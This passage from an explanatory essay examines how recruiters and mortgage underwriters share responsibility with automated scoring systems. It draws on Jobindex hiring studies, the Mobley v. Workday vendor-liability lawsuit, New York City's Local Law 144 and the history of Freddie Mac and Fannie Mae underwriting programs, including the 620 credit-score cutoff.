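Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance as the share of women in the database who were selected divided by the share of men who were, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment by this measure. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the people at the top of the system's lists, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters ignored the recommendations and 0.85 when they considered the recommendations and then searched for themselves.

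In that last group of vacancies, the ratio was 0.79 among the recommended people whom recruiters contacted and 0.88 among those they found afterwards. Recruiters therefore improved on the system's list both by choosing from it selectively and by adding to it. They acted as owners of the decision, whatever they might say about it. Kaya and Bogers write that Jobindex recruiters have "the end responsibility" for whom they contact, but this describes the recruiters' role, not how they feel about it.

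The comparison between the groups of vacancies is less reliable. Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often based on the vacancy's apparent difficulty and industry, so differences between the vacancies may account for part of the result. The measure also compares the people selected with everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated every qualified woman fairly. The paper also gives the gap between the two ratios, 0.854 and 0.813, as 0.063, but it is 0.041.

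Kaya and Bogers attribute the improvement to scrutiny, because the ratio tended to rise from the people recruiters saw to those whose CVs they opened, and again to those they contacted. This is plausible, but contacting someone shows approval as well as attention, and the study does not show how carefully recruiters considered the people they passed over. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance. If recruiters' personal commitment made a large difference to fairness, one might expect them to vary more, although they all used the same search engine and the result for any single vacancy depends heavily on chance.

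Recruiters can review each applicant less and still own their decisions. The recruiters in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment did not speak with the applicants Anna interviewed, yet they spent longer evaluating what those applicants had said. At Jobindex, recruiters could start from the software's list and still look beyond it. At micro1, recruiters had thousands of applicants who were already graded, and they rarely opened the evidence behind the grades. They made fewer decisions with better information, but they would have struggled to explain why someone had missed the standard without repeating the AI's rating.

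Employers also decide how to use the time that automation saves. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy during busy periods, which Kaya and Bogers think may explain why gender balance varied from month to month. Aka and colleagues suggest that more human involvement might affect recruiters' sense of "process ownership" and their confidence in the person hired, but leave the question open. They count the 78 hours that recruiters save as $4,300 in lower labour costs. In that time, recruiters could have looked at more than 1,500 of the applications that nobody considered, at three minutes each.

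## Mobley v. Workday and the division of responsibility between employers and vendors

Most of the Swedish employers that Larsson and colleagues surveyed would hold the company using a discriminatory hiring system responsible, not the system's supplier. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in the federal court in San Francisco, tests whether US law can hold the supplier liable too. Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sued Workday in 2023. Workday told the court that more than 11,500 organisations use its software for human resources, payroll and purchasing, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). By late 2026 the court had not decided whether the software discriminated against Mobley or anyone else. Its rulings concern whom applicants may sue, on what legal theory, and how many may sue together.

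### A rejection at 1:50 in the morning

Mobley is an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He holds a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises his allegations. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform, and every application had failed. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that mirrored the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

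The court made no finding on whether these claims are true. Workday had asked it to dismiss the case, a type of motion that Bussing calls "a legal 'So what?'" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law.

Judge Rita Lin thought the timing of the emails made it plausible that software had rejected Mobley. But an applicant gets the same quick email whether the vendor's model scored him low or he failed a knockout question the employer's staff wrote. The 1:50 a.m. email therefore suggests automation, but it doesn't show whether the software applied the vendor's judgement or the employer's.

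The court had dismissed Mobley's first complaint partly for a similar reason. The law firm Proskauer (2024) reported that the court found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" was supposed to be discriminatory. In his amended complaint, Mobley alleged that Workday's tools relied on biased training data and recommended whether employers should accept or reject an application. He also said many of the jobs required personality tests on which people with depression or anxiety were likely to do worse.

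Before the hearing on that complaint, the judge sent both sides a list of questions. One was whether Mobley had alleged enough to show that Workday designed its tools to take an active part in decisions, "rather than simply automating criteria preset by employers" (Lin, 2024, *Notice of Questions*).

Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," a spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The company also says its technology considers only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age.

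### When a vendor becomes the employer's agent

Workday argued that US laws against job discrimination do not cover a software vendor. In July 2024, Judge Lin ruled that these laws could cover Workday if it acted as its customers' *agent*, meaning that employers had handed it part of their work.

Her argument begins with three laws against discrimination, one covering race and sex, one age and one disability. Each defines an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country had held that an outside firm can itself be liable once an employer delegates to it something employers traditionally do themselves. In a 1982 case, an outside administrator of retirement benefits used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The court held the administrator liable because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it.

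Lin then had to decide whether Mobley had described such a delegation. She reasoned that deciding which applicants to reject is central to what the discrimination laws regulate, since they forbid employers to refuse to hire people on certain grounds. An employer that lets software determine who reaches an interview has delegated part of that work. This is true whether a program or a person does the work, because the earlier courts had looked at the function delegated, not at how the agent performed it.

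The 2024 order distinguishes software that performs a hiring function from software that an employer merely uses. In its example, an employer sorts people by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program took no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider does not become an agent by delivering rejections either. If Mobley's allegations were true, Workday's tools did perform a hiring function, because they recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria.

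The forklift question for the warehouse vacancy would fall on the spreadsheet's side of this line, because the employer chose the condition and the software only compared answers with it. The match score would fall on the other side, because the vendor's model determines what counts as a good fit. A rule that rejects anyone with fewer than seven of ten required skills is harder to classify, because the employer wrote the rule but the software may have to decide whether "stock control" on a résumé counts as "inventory management".

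The degree of automation is therefore a poor guide to the vendor's liability. A vendor can be free of liability when a knockout question rejects 100 people without human involvement, but might be an agent when it supplies a score that a recruiter reads and weighs.

At the hearing, Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the law did not reach the vendor, nobody would be liable for it in such a case. She thought the word "agent" was in the law to prevent this.

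The example is persuasive but extreme, and Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination for lack of supporting facts. The surviving claims concern *disparate impact*, in which a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, intentionally or not. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing how its software works, so the gap in the law is smaller for these claims.

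A better argument for vendor liability in disparate impact cases is that a lawsuit against any one employer might never reveal a pattern of rejections that a common tool caused across many employers. A rejected applicant usually sees one result from each employer, which proves very little. Lin treated Mobley's 100-odd rejections as comparable to one employer's rejection of more than 100 qualified applicants who shared his traits.

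None of this releases the employer from liability. Lin cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision for the principle that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring. A vendor can also be an agent only if it acts for an employer. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she took a similar view of California's discrimination law in June 2026. Under that law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is liable.

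Mobley nevertheless sued only the vendor. Lin dismissed an early claim that Workday had helped employers discriminate, because Mobley had not identified any employer that had done so. She also rejected his theory that Workday was an employment agency, since he had found the vacancies himself and had not shown that Workday looked for candidates on employers' behalf.

### Fifteen thousand applicants and a "low" score

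US age discrimination law lets people sue together as a *collective*, which each person must choose to join. A judge can approve a notice inviting people to join before the evidence is complete, then examine later whether their cases are similar enough to stay together. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) took the first of these steps. The order covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations".

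Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, so nobody could belong to the group. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that picks out the skills in a job posting and in an application, compares them, and labels each applicant "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". In her view, an applicant labeled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software could not reject anyone by itself. She told the two sides to discuss whether any label below "strong" should count.

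The order excludes applicants whom the software removed using only the employer's criteria. Other applicants are included only if the software's unfavourable result reached the employer or led to automatic rejection.

The injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so the applicants do not have to show at this stage that they would have got the job. Lin also held that the central question, whether the software disadvantages older applicants, is the same however much weight a particular employer gives to its results. This makes it practical to hear thousands of claims together, but it leaves out how recruiters used the results, which matters for ownership of the decision. Applicants labelled "low" would have the same standing to join whether the recruiter read all their files or never opened them.

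Workday said that employers had used its platform to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period, and warned that the notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin replied that this estimate ignored the limits she had placed on the group. The deadline for joining was March 7, 2026, according to a notice carried by the radio station KCCR. More than 15,000 people joined to pursue a claim, but this figure doesn't measure how many people received a low score or lost a job because of one.

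### Evidence that neither side can easily get

Workday has also argued that the age law protects only employees, not applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive. Lin disagreed in March 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit before the case had finished (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). If a higher court accepts Workday's argument, the age claims could fail even if the software did disadvantage older applicants.

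*Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in September the applicants asked Judge Lin to let them represent much larger classes, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. They argue that the tools apply common screening logic across employers, so a court can decide the question of bias once for everyone. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, they attribute the disparities partly to the tools' use of historical hiring data.

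Workday opposed this request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the existing age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its briefs, in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

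Workday argues that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to blaming the software for every rejection, but most applicants for a popular job are unsuccessful with or without such software. Suppose that employers without the feature interview 5% of applicants under forty and 5% of those over forty, while employers with it interview 6% and 3%. At employers with the feature, older applicants would be half as likely as younger ones to get an interview, yet nearly all older applicants to both groups of employers would report rejection or silence.

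A proper comparison requires the applicants' ages. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the plaintiffs' data did not include it. The plaintiffs have had difficulty getting better data partly because of Workday's contracts. Under its standard agreement, the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content" (quoted in CDF Labor Law, 2026). In May 2026 Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand.

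When the applicants asked employers for the data instead, some replied that they should get it from Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday could say that the records belonged to its customers, while the customers could point out that Workday stored them. Beeler encouraged everyone to work together on a solution.

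The applicants' lawyers had also been slow. In an earlier order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found strong evidence that they had been "asleep at the wheel". It noted that they had not subpoenaed any third parties, although they had received a customer list on October 7, 2025.

### What a recruiter can find out about a bought product

Workday says publicly that it tests its products for bias, but recruiters may not be able to get the results. Beeler ruled that the company did not have to give the applicants its test data, because its lawyers had selected the data and the purpose of the testing was to get legal advice. She also held that mentioning the tests in its "AI Fact Sheet" did not oblige Workday to disclose them. The ruling concerned opponents in a lawsuit, so Workday could choose to tell its customers more.

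Lawyers give employers and vendors conflicting advice about bias testing. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, recommends asking vendors to document how they test for bias and to give contractual assurances about discrimination. Maatman and colleagues recommend that companies using AI in hiring put their bias testing under the direction of lawyers to keep it confidential. A vendor that follows this advice has a reason to refuse an employer that asks for documentation. A contractual assurance may help the employer recover money if the tool proves discriminatory, but it won't help a recruiter decide whether to trust a particular score.

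Even a full set of bias tests, which compare how different groups fare, would not show whether people with higher scores do the job better. Checking that is called *validation*. A tool could treat every group alike and still be useless for choosing warehouse supervisors.

A recruiter can learn more about how her own company uses the product. Workday's customers choose whether to turn Candidate Skills Match on, so someone at the company should know whether it is running and who made that choice. She can also examine the job posting, because the feature compares applications with the skills it finds there. A suitable applicant may be labelled "low" because of a requirement the recruiter copied from an old advertisement. If she reads only the applicants labelled "strong", she will miss those labelled "pending" or "unable to score", whom the software has not rated.

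Her own vacancies attract too few applicants for her to tell whether the labels disadvantage older people, but her employer might be able to tell. Suppose it collects a year's applications and estimates age from graduation dates, a method Lin suggested for identifying members of the collective. If the software labelled 30% of 2,000 younger applicants "low" and 50% of 1,000 older ones, the employer would have good reason to investigate. The gap would not prove unlawful discrimination, since the groups might differ in relevant skills, but the employer could ask the vendor about that specific difference.

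Workday, by contrast, knows how its model works but has limited access to data about the applicants it scores. Its contracts bar it from viewing applicants' confidential data without a court order, although it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can identify an applicant's score. An employer that owns the applicant records therefore has a weak argument that only the vendor could have checked for bias.

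US regulators now give employers less help with such checks. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss and cited its own guidance on how to assess whether hiring software disadvantages a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that this guidance was later deleted and that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before that order, the EEOC had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still bring disparate impact claims.

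### New York City's exception for human discretion

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated employment decision tool to have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, to publish a summary of the results and to notify candidates. But the law covers a tool only if its output is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

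The city's rules interpret that phrase narrowly. A score counts only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The employer judges whether its tool meets this definition. If it decides that its recruiters keep enough discretion, it can conclude that the law does not apply and publish nothing.

The match score alone determined that nobody would read 250 of the 300 applications to the warehouse employer. The employer could reasonably say that its recruiter also considered work history and her own reading of the résumé, but only for the 50 applicants whose files she opened. An employer that thinks only of the files its staff discuss could sincerely conclude that the law does not apply, even though no person exercised discretion over most of the applicants.

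This makes the law hard to enforce. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The 2024 study *Null Compliance* is named after this problem. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

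The exception also gives employers a legal reason to emphasise human control. A New York employer may avoid the audit requirement by saying that its recruiters decide, and Workday defends itself in California by saying that its customers' recruiters decide. A recruiter who tells an interviewer that she makes every decision may therefore be repeating her company's official position.

In Connecticut, by contrast, Mills reports that a state law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An employer there cannot blame the software, whether or not the vendor is also liable.

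### Whether liability for both weakens responsibility

The main argument for holding both parties liable is that each controls something the other does not. A vendor can correct a fault in its model for all its customers at once. The employer writes the job requirements, decides whether to switch on the scores and can see whom it hired. If only one party were liable, the other would have less reason to look for faults or ask about them.

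Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, argues that courts should not hold vendors liable for disparate impact when the employer is "ultimately in charge". It asks readers whether they will blame AI for their decisions or "own up". The worry behind this is reasonable, since a recruiter who hears that Workday may be liable for a biased score could conclude that checking the score is Workday's job. If the employer and vendor are both liable, they could also spend years arguing about which of them made the decision.

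But on Lin's reasoning, a vendor can be liable for what it does as an agent while the employer remains liable for its own hiring, so shared liability does not mean that each bears half. The disputes over data in this case arose because one company stored records that others owned, not because liability was shared, since Workday is the only defendant. Holding both vendor and employer liable seems the better rule, but it will do little for applicants unless someone also has a clear duty to keep the scores, test them and produce the results.

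Legal liability does not show whether recruiters feel responsible for rejections. The discrimination laws in this case apply to organisations, and the Ninth Circuit held in 1993 that individual supervisors are not personally liable under the race and sex law or the age law. A recruiter on an employer's staff would therefore probably owe nothing under those laws, whatever happens to Workday or her employer. She might still regret leaving a qualified applicant's file unopened, or she might feel no responsibility even if her employer had to pay damages. In its briefs, Workday attributes the rejections to people in her position, but it is making a legal argument about who had the power to decide. The briefs do not establish that those people looked at the applications or regarded the rejections as their own.

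## The move from human to automated mortgage underwriting

The organisations behind the main underwriting software in the US mortgage market also buy the loans, whereas a hiring-software vendor such as Workday doesn't employ the people its customers choose. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies chartered by Congress, purchase mortgages from lenders, who can then lend the money again. In the mid-1990s each company began offering lenders a program that reported within minutes how it would treat a loan. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that lenders used these systems for about two-thirds of US mortgages made in 2023. An underwriter who turns down a home buyer may therefore be applying a standard set by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, through a formula she cannot see.

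### How underwriters judged a file before the mid-1990s

Underwriters used to check paper files against a list of limits. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, call these limits knockout rules. One capped the loan as a share of the home's value. Others capped the borrower's monthly payments as a share of income, normally 28% for housing costs and 36% for all regular debts.

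A file that met every limit was easy to approve, but many files missed one. The underwriter then had to decide whether a large down payment made up for high debts, or whether a spotless credit history made up for a small down payment. Engineers who tried to copy this reasoning for the lender Countrywide described underwriting as an art that each generation taught the next, and called the process "intuitive rather than scientific".

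An underwriter working this way had good reason to think of a refusal as her own, because she had read the file, judged it herself and could explain what troubled her. But she had little chance of finding out whether she was right. If she approved 400 loans a year and 2% eventually defaulted, she would have eight failures to learn from, spread over several years, and some would result from divorces or redundancies that nobody could have foreseen. She would not find out whether the people she refused would have repaid.

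Countrywide's program, introduced in 1993, imitated expert underwriters. Such programs made decisions faster and more consistent, but by 1995 people in the industry doubted their accuracy because nobody had checked whether the experts' reasoning was sound. Other companies searched records of past loans for what had predicted default. The size of the down payment and the borrower's credit score did, but the ratio of debt payments to income, which underwriters had checked carefully, added very little. Foote and colleagues suggest this is because a borrower who loses her job may be unable to pay even if the ratio was low when she took out the loan.

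### A worksheet, then two programs

Freddie Mac first put these findings on a single sheet of paper, the Gold Measure Worksheet. An underwriter added or subtracted points for each feature of the loan, and a total of 15 or less met Freddie Mac's standard. In one example from Foote and colleagues, a borrower had a 10% down payment and debt payments above half her income. Her debts added 30 points, but a credit score over 790 took off 16, so she passed with 14. Under the old rules, her debts would have been the obvious reason to refuse her. In another example, a borrower had modest debts, but his credit score of 640 added 17 points and put him over the limit.

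Ann Schnare, a Freddie Mac executive, saw this ability to weigh one factor against another as the main attraction of the statistical approach. In American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, she said the traditional guidelines had "some real truth in them" but did not let lenders make such trade-offs or notice when several small risks added up to a large one.

Freddie Mac released its underwriting program, Loan Prospector, in 1995, and Fannie Mae introduced Desktop Underwriter at about the same time. Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules, while early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines. Lenders tended to adopt the program of whichever company already bought their loans, so Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could compare early users of each within the same ZIP code. Lending at high multiples of income rose by about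 10% more among Loan Prospector's users. Automation shortened the wait between application and closing by only about four days on average, so the new rules seem to have mattered more than the speed. A borrower with high debts could therefore get a different answer depending on which company bought her lender's loans.

Louise Beyler of Gainesville, Georgia, was one borrower who benefited from automated underwriting. She was self-employed, earned $19,000 a year and wanted a $105,500 home that would take nearly 45% of her income. Her lender approved the loan in three days with the technology's help. Her case is unlikely to be typical, because it comes from a 1996 article that promoted automated underwriting and was co-written by Peter Zorn of Freddie Mac. But it does show what changed, since many human underwriters would have rejected her application because of the 45% figure.

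By 2002, lenders were making about two-thirds of all home mortgages through these two programs or their own systems, according to *Automated Underwriting* (2006), a post on the blog Credit Slips.

### One file from application to decision

Suppose a self-employed electrician wants to buy a $250,000 house with a 10% down payment. He tells a loan officer that he earns $6,000 a month. The officer checks his credit score, which is 650, and suggests a suitable type of loan. If the score had been much lower, the officer might have advised him to come back in a year, and no lender would have recorded a refusal.

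The loan officer then enters the application into Loan Product Advisor, as Freddie Mac now calls its program. The mortgage would cost $1,500 a month and the electrician already pays $600 on other debts, so together his payments would come to 35% of his income. The program also takes into account his savings, his repayment history and the property type. It returns "accept", which means the loan looks safe enough, and shows that the loan is eligible for purchase.

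Before the electrician can get the mortgage, he still has to supply tax returns and bank statements, and an appraiser has to value the house. His returns show an average income of only $4,500 a month over two years, because he hurt his back and lost several months' work. The loan officer corrects the figure and submits the file again. The payments now come to 47% of his income, and the program returns "caution".

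The lender can still make the loan, but only after an underwriter has reviewed the whole file. According to *Freddie Mac Guidelines*, a summary on the website Homebuyer.com, she must find the borrower's credit reputation, his capacity to repay and the value of the property acceptable, both separately and together. She also needs a written analysis and factors that offset the risk. She might note that the electrician has been in the trade for eleven years, is working full-time again and has never missed a rent payment, though his rent was nearly as high as the new mortgage payment. Or she might decide that, with a bad back and few savings, he should not take on the debt.

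The underwriter's job would have been narrower if the tax returns had confirmed $6,000. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, note that the underwriter makes the final decision whatever the program recommends. However, she mostly has to verify the facts when the program accepts a file, and also has to decide what they mean when it issues a caution.

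The loan officer has no authority to approve the electrician's mortgage, but he influences the outcome. He decides which documents to ask for and whether to mention the injury in a covering note. If he never explains the low income, the underwriter may see only a business in decline. The recommendation also depends on the figures he enters, so a loan officer who wants a particular answer can influence it to some extent.

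### Why lenders follow an "accept"

An "accept" from Loan Prospector meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without analysing it further, which was valuable to a lender that needed to sell one loan to fund the next. Competitors could build programs around the published manual guidelines, but a loan that met only the hidden automated rules needed Freddie Mac's own program to qualify.

The other incentive is some protection from having to buy back loans. A lender that sells a mortgage vouches that it meets the buyer's requirements. If it doesn't, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac can make the lender buy it back and bear the loss. If a lender earned $3,000 on each loan it sold and lost $60,000 on each one it had to buy back, one buyback would cancel out the earnings from 20 other loans. According to *Freddie Mac Guidelines*, an "accept" gives the lender some relief from this liability. The relief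 doesn't cover false information, so the tax returns matter even when the program returns an "accept."

This leaves the underwriter much more exposed when she approves a loan after a "caution" than when she follows an "accept". If she follows an "accept" and the electrician defaults, she can show that the file was accurate and that the loan buyer's own program approved it. If she approves him after a "caution", her written analysis is the lender's defence, and a reviewer may read it years later knowing how the loan turned out. That gives her a reason to think hard about approving him, but also a reason to avoid the decision by refusing him.

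Fear of repurchase can also make lenders stricter than the program, and is partly why some add their own requirements, known as *overlays*. When house prices fell in the late 2000s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac demanded that lenders buy back more loans, and lenders began following the rules more carefully. In September 2012, the two companies began to limit how long after a sale they could make such demands and to explain more clearly which kinds of defect would trigger one.

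Lenders use the programs even when they don't sell the loans. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) calculated that 25% of US home-purchase mortgages from 2018 to 2024 went through underwriting systems designed for government lending programs or for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, but were neither part of those programs nor bought by either company. An "accept" is a widely understood sign of quality, and it also saves money. One Bank of America executive complained in 2003 about manual processes "eating around profitability", and pressure to cut such costs leaves underwriters little time to second-guess a favourable result.

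### The comparison that underwriters lost

The best-known test of human underwriters against a scoring system began in the mid-1990s, when Freddie Mac bought about 1,000 mortgages from a major lender under a program for lower-income borrowers. Freddie Mac's quality-control staff found that the loans looked riskier than its guidelines allowed. John Straka described the test in a 2000 article, which Foote and colleagues recount.

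Freddie Mac scored 700 of the loans with the Gold Measure Worksheet in a few hours, and about half met the standard. Underwriters then took six months to review all 1,000 files. They also approved about half, but often not the same loans. Over the three years after the loans were made, those that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed, and fell 30 days behind nine times as often. Straka wrote that the underwriters' ratings did "not much better (if better) than flipping coins". The loans they had rejected performed almost exactly the same as the ones they had approved.

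Gates, Perry and Zorn used the same group of loans in a 2002 study of Loan Prospector. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn 2003) reprints the results. The researchers ran nearly 1,000 of the mortgages through reconstructions of the program's 1995 and 2000 versions, then checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001. The table combines their published subgroups. A delinquency rate of 1 equals the sample average, which a footnote in the paper implies was about 10%.

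| Who judged the loans | Share approved | Delinquency among approved loans | Delinquency among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 51.5% | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | 0.21 | 1.63 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87.4% | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The borrowers whom underwriters had approved did slightly worse than those they had doubted. The 1995 program was far better at separating stronger borrowers from weaker ones, and it was usually more accurate when it disagreed with the underwriters. Borrowers accepted only by the program fell behind at a fifth of the average rate, compared with 1.75 times the average for those accepted only by the underwriters.

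Straka, Gates and Zorn all worked for Freddie Mac, which had built the program and wanted lenders to use it. The company also had legal reasons to welcome the result. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants* suggested that the 2002 study could affect new class actions against Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and it would be hard to produce a gap as large as the 1995 version's by presentation alone. But the two studies count as one piece of evidence about underwriters because they cover the same loans from the same lender.

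The sample was also limited because the lender's own staff had already approved every borrower in it. The reviewers therefore had no chance to show that they could spot hopeless applicants, though the worksheet and the program had the same handicap and still did well. The reviewers worked from files, so the test did not measure the judgment of loan officers who know a borrower's trade and family. The 2000 version may have had an advantage, because by then Freddie Mac had seen several more years of repayments on loans from this period.

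Even with these reservations, the result challenges the view that personal judgement is a safeguard. These underwriters fully owned their decisions, reading each file and forming a view, but on this evidence their care did not help the lender or the creditworthy borrowers they would have turned away.

In the table, the 2000 version of Loan Prospector approved almost twice as many borrowers as the 1995 version, and the ones it approved were more than three times as likely to fall behind. Better statistics can rank borrowers more accurately, but someone at Freddie Mac still had to choose how much risk to take on. In 2006 the company changed the program again so that thousands of borderline borrowers would get an "accept", partly to meet its targets for affordable housing, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Housing Goals Prompt Freddie Underwriting Changes* (2006). An underwriter who followed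 the program would have approved different people after that change, even if her own judgment of them had stayed the same.

### The dispute over 620

In July 1995, Michael Stamper, Freddie Mac's head of risk management, wrote to lenders about loans that their staff still underwrote by hand. He recommended a basic review for borrowers with credit scores above 660, and a more comprehensive one for those between 620 and 660. For borrowers below 620, underwriters were to examine every aspect of the credit history and treat the score as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. Freddie Mac had found that borrowers below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660. Fannie Mae recommended the same cutoffs within a few months.

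The credit score of 620 later became evidence in an argument about the 2008 financial crisis. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010) studied subprime mortgages, which lenders made to riskier borrowers and sold to investors in bundles. Among loans with limited proof of income, those just above 620 defaulted around 10% to 25% more often than those just below, even though a borrower with a score of 621 should be very slightly safer than one with 619.

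Keys and colleagues argued that investors used a credit score of 620 as a rule-of-thumb cutoff, so lenders could sell loans above it more easily. A lender that expected to sell a loan had less reason to question the borrower closely about their job. Just below 620, the lender might have to keep the loan, so it checked more carefully and turned away more of the borrowers who would have defaulted.

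Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accepted that lenders screened differently on either side of a credit score of 620, but attributed this to lenders adopting the cutoff from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's underwriting guidelines. Investigating a borrower properly costs about the same whatever the score, but prevents more losses when the score is low. Even a lender that intends to keep every loan might therefore investigate only borrowers below a cutoff. Similarly, in Dell'Acqua's model, recruiters check less when a tool's score already makes the answer likely.

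The two explanations predict different sales patterns. If easier sale caused the lax checks, a loan just above 620 should be more likely to be sold than one just below. Keys and colleagues had data on loans that lenders had already sold. Many more of these had scores just above 620 than just below, but that would also happen if lenders made more loans just above 620 and sold the same share on both sides. Bubb and Kaufman also examined loans that lenders had kept, and concluded that the pattern fitted the underwriting explanation and not the sales one.

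Stamper's letter supports Bubb and Kaufman's account of where the 620 cutoff came from, because in it he told underwriters to look harder at applicants with scores below 620, years before the subprime boom. The letter is weaker evidence about why subprime lenders were still using the cutoff a decade later. It began as advice about where to spend effort, but lenders could have come to use it as a convenient point above which to stop screening carefully.

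On Keys and colleagues' reading, lenders checked the borrowers whose losses they expected to bear and neglected the rest, so the prospect of selling a loan weakened their sense that the decision was theirs. On Bubb and Kaufman's reading, the lender may have cared equally about both borrowers and followed a sensible rule about where checking was worthwhile. In that case, an underwriter who approved a borrower at 621 with little checking was relying on whoever wrote the guideline, much as a recruiter relies on a match score. Neither set of researchers asked underwriters what they thought they were doing. In both accounts, underwriters examined the borrower at 619 more closely, which made refusal more likely.

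Fannie Mae's rules kept the cutoff for three decades. In November 2025, Fannie Mae announced that it would stop requiring a minimum score of 620 for loans submitted through Desktop Underwriter and rely on the program's wider analysis of the borrower. That July, the companies' regulator had said that lenders would be able to use VantageScore 4.0, a competitor to the FICO score. Removing the minimum does not require lenders to approve a borrower with a score of 612, but a lender that keeps 620 as an overlay can no longer attribute the number to Fannie Mae.

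### How often lenders depart from the recommendation

Since 2018, most US lenders have had to report the underwriting program's recommendation on each mortgage application along with their own decision. Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential version of these records to examine nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. The lender's decision differed from the recommendation in 9% of them.

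Most disagreements were cases where lenders refused applicants the programs had recommended for approval. Out of every 100 applications, the programs recommended about 94 for approval, and lenders refused around 7% of those. Of the other six, lenders refused about 60% and approved the rest. Lenders therefore turned down roughly ten applicants in 100, and about two-thirds of those refusals went against a favourable recommendation, so a loan officer who blamed the program for a refusal would usually be wrong.

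The underwriter did not necessarily disagree with the program's judgement in each of these cases. Some applicants, like the electrician, could not prove the income they had claimed, and some houses turned out to be worth less than the price. In other cases the lender had an overlay, which an underwriter may be no more able to change than the program's formula. The approvals after an unfavourable recommendation are better evidence of individual judgement, because somebody usually had to accept an explanation or find an offsetting strength. They made up only about 2% of all applications, but around 40% of those the program had not recommended for approval.

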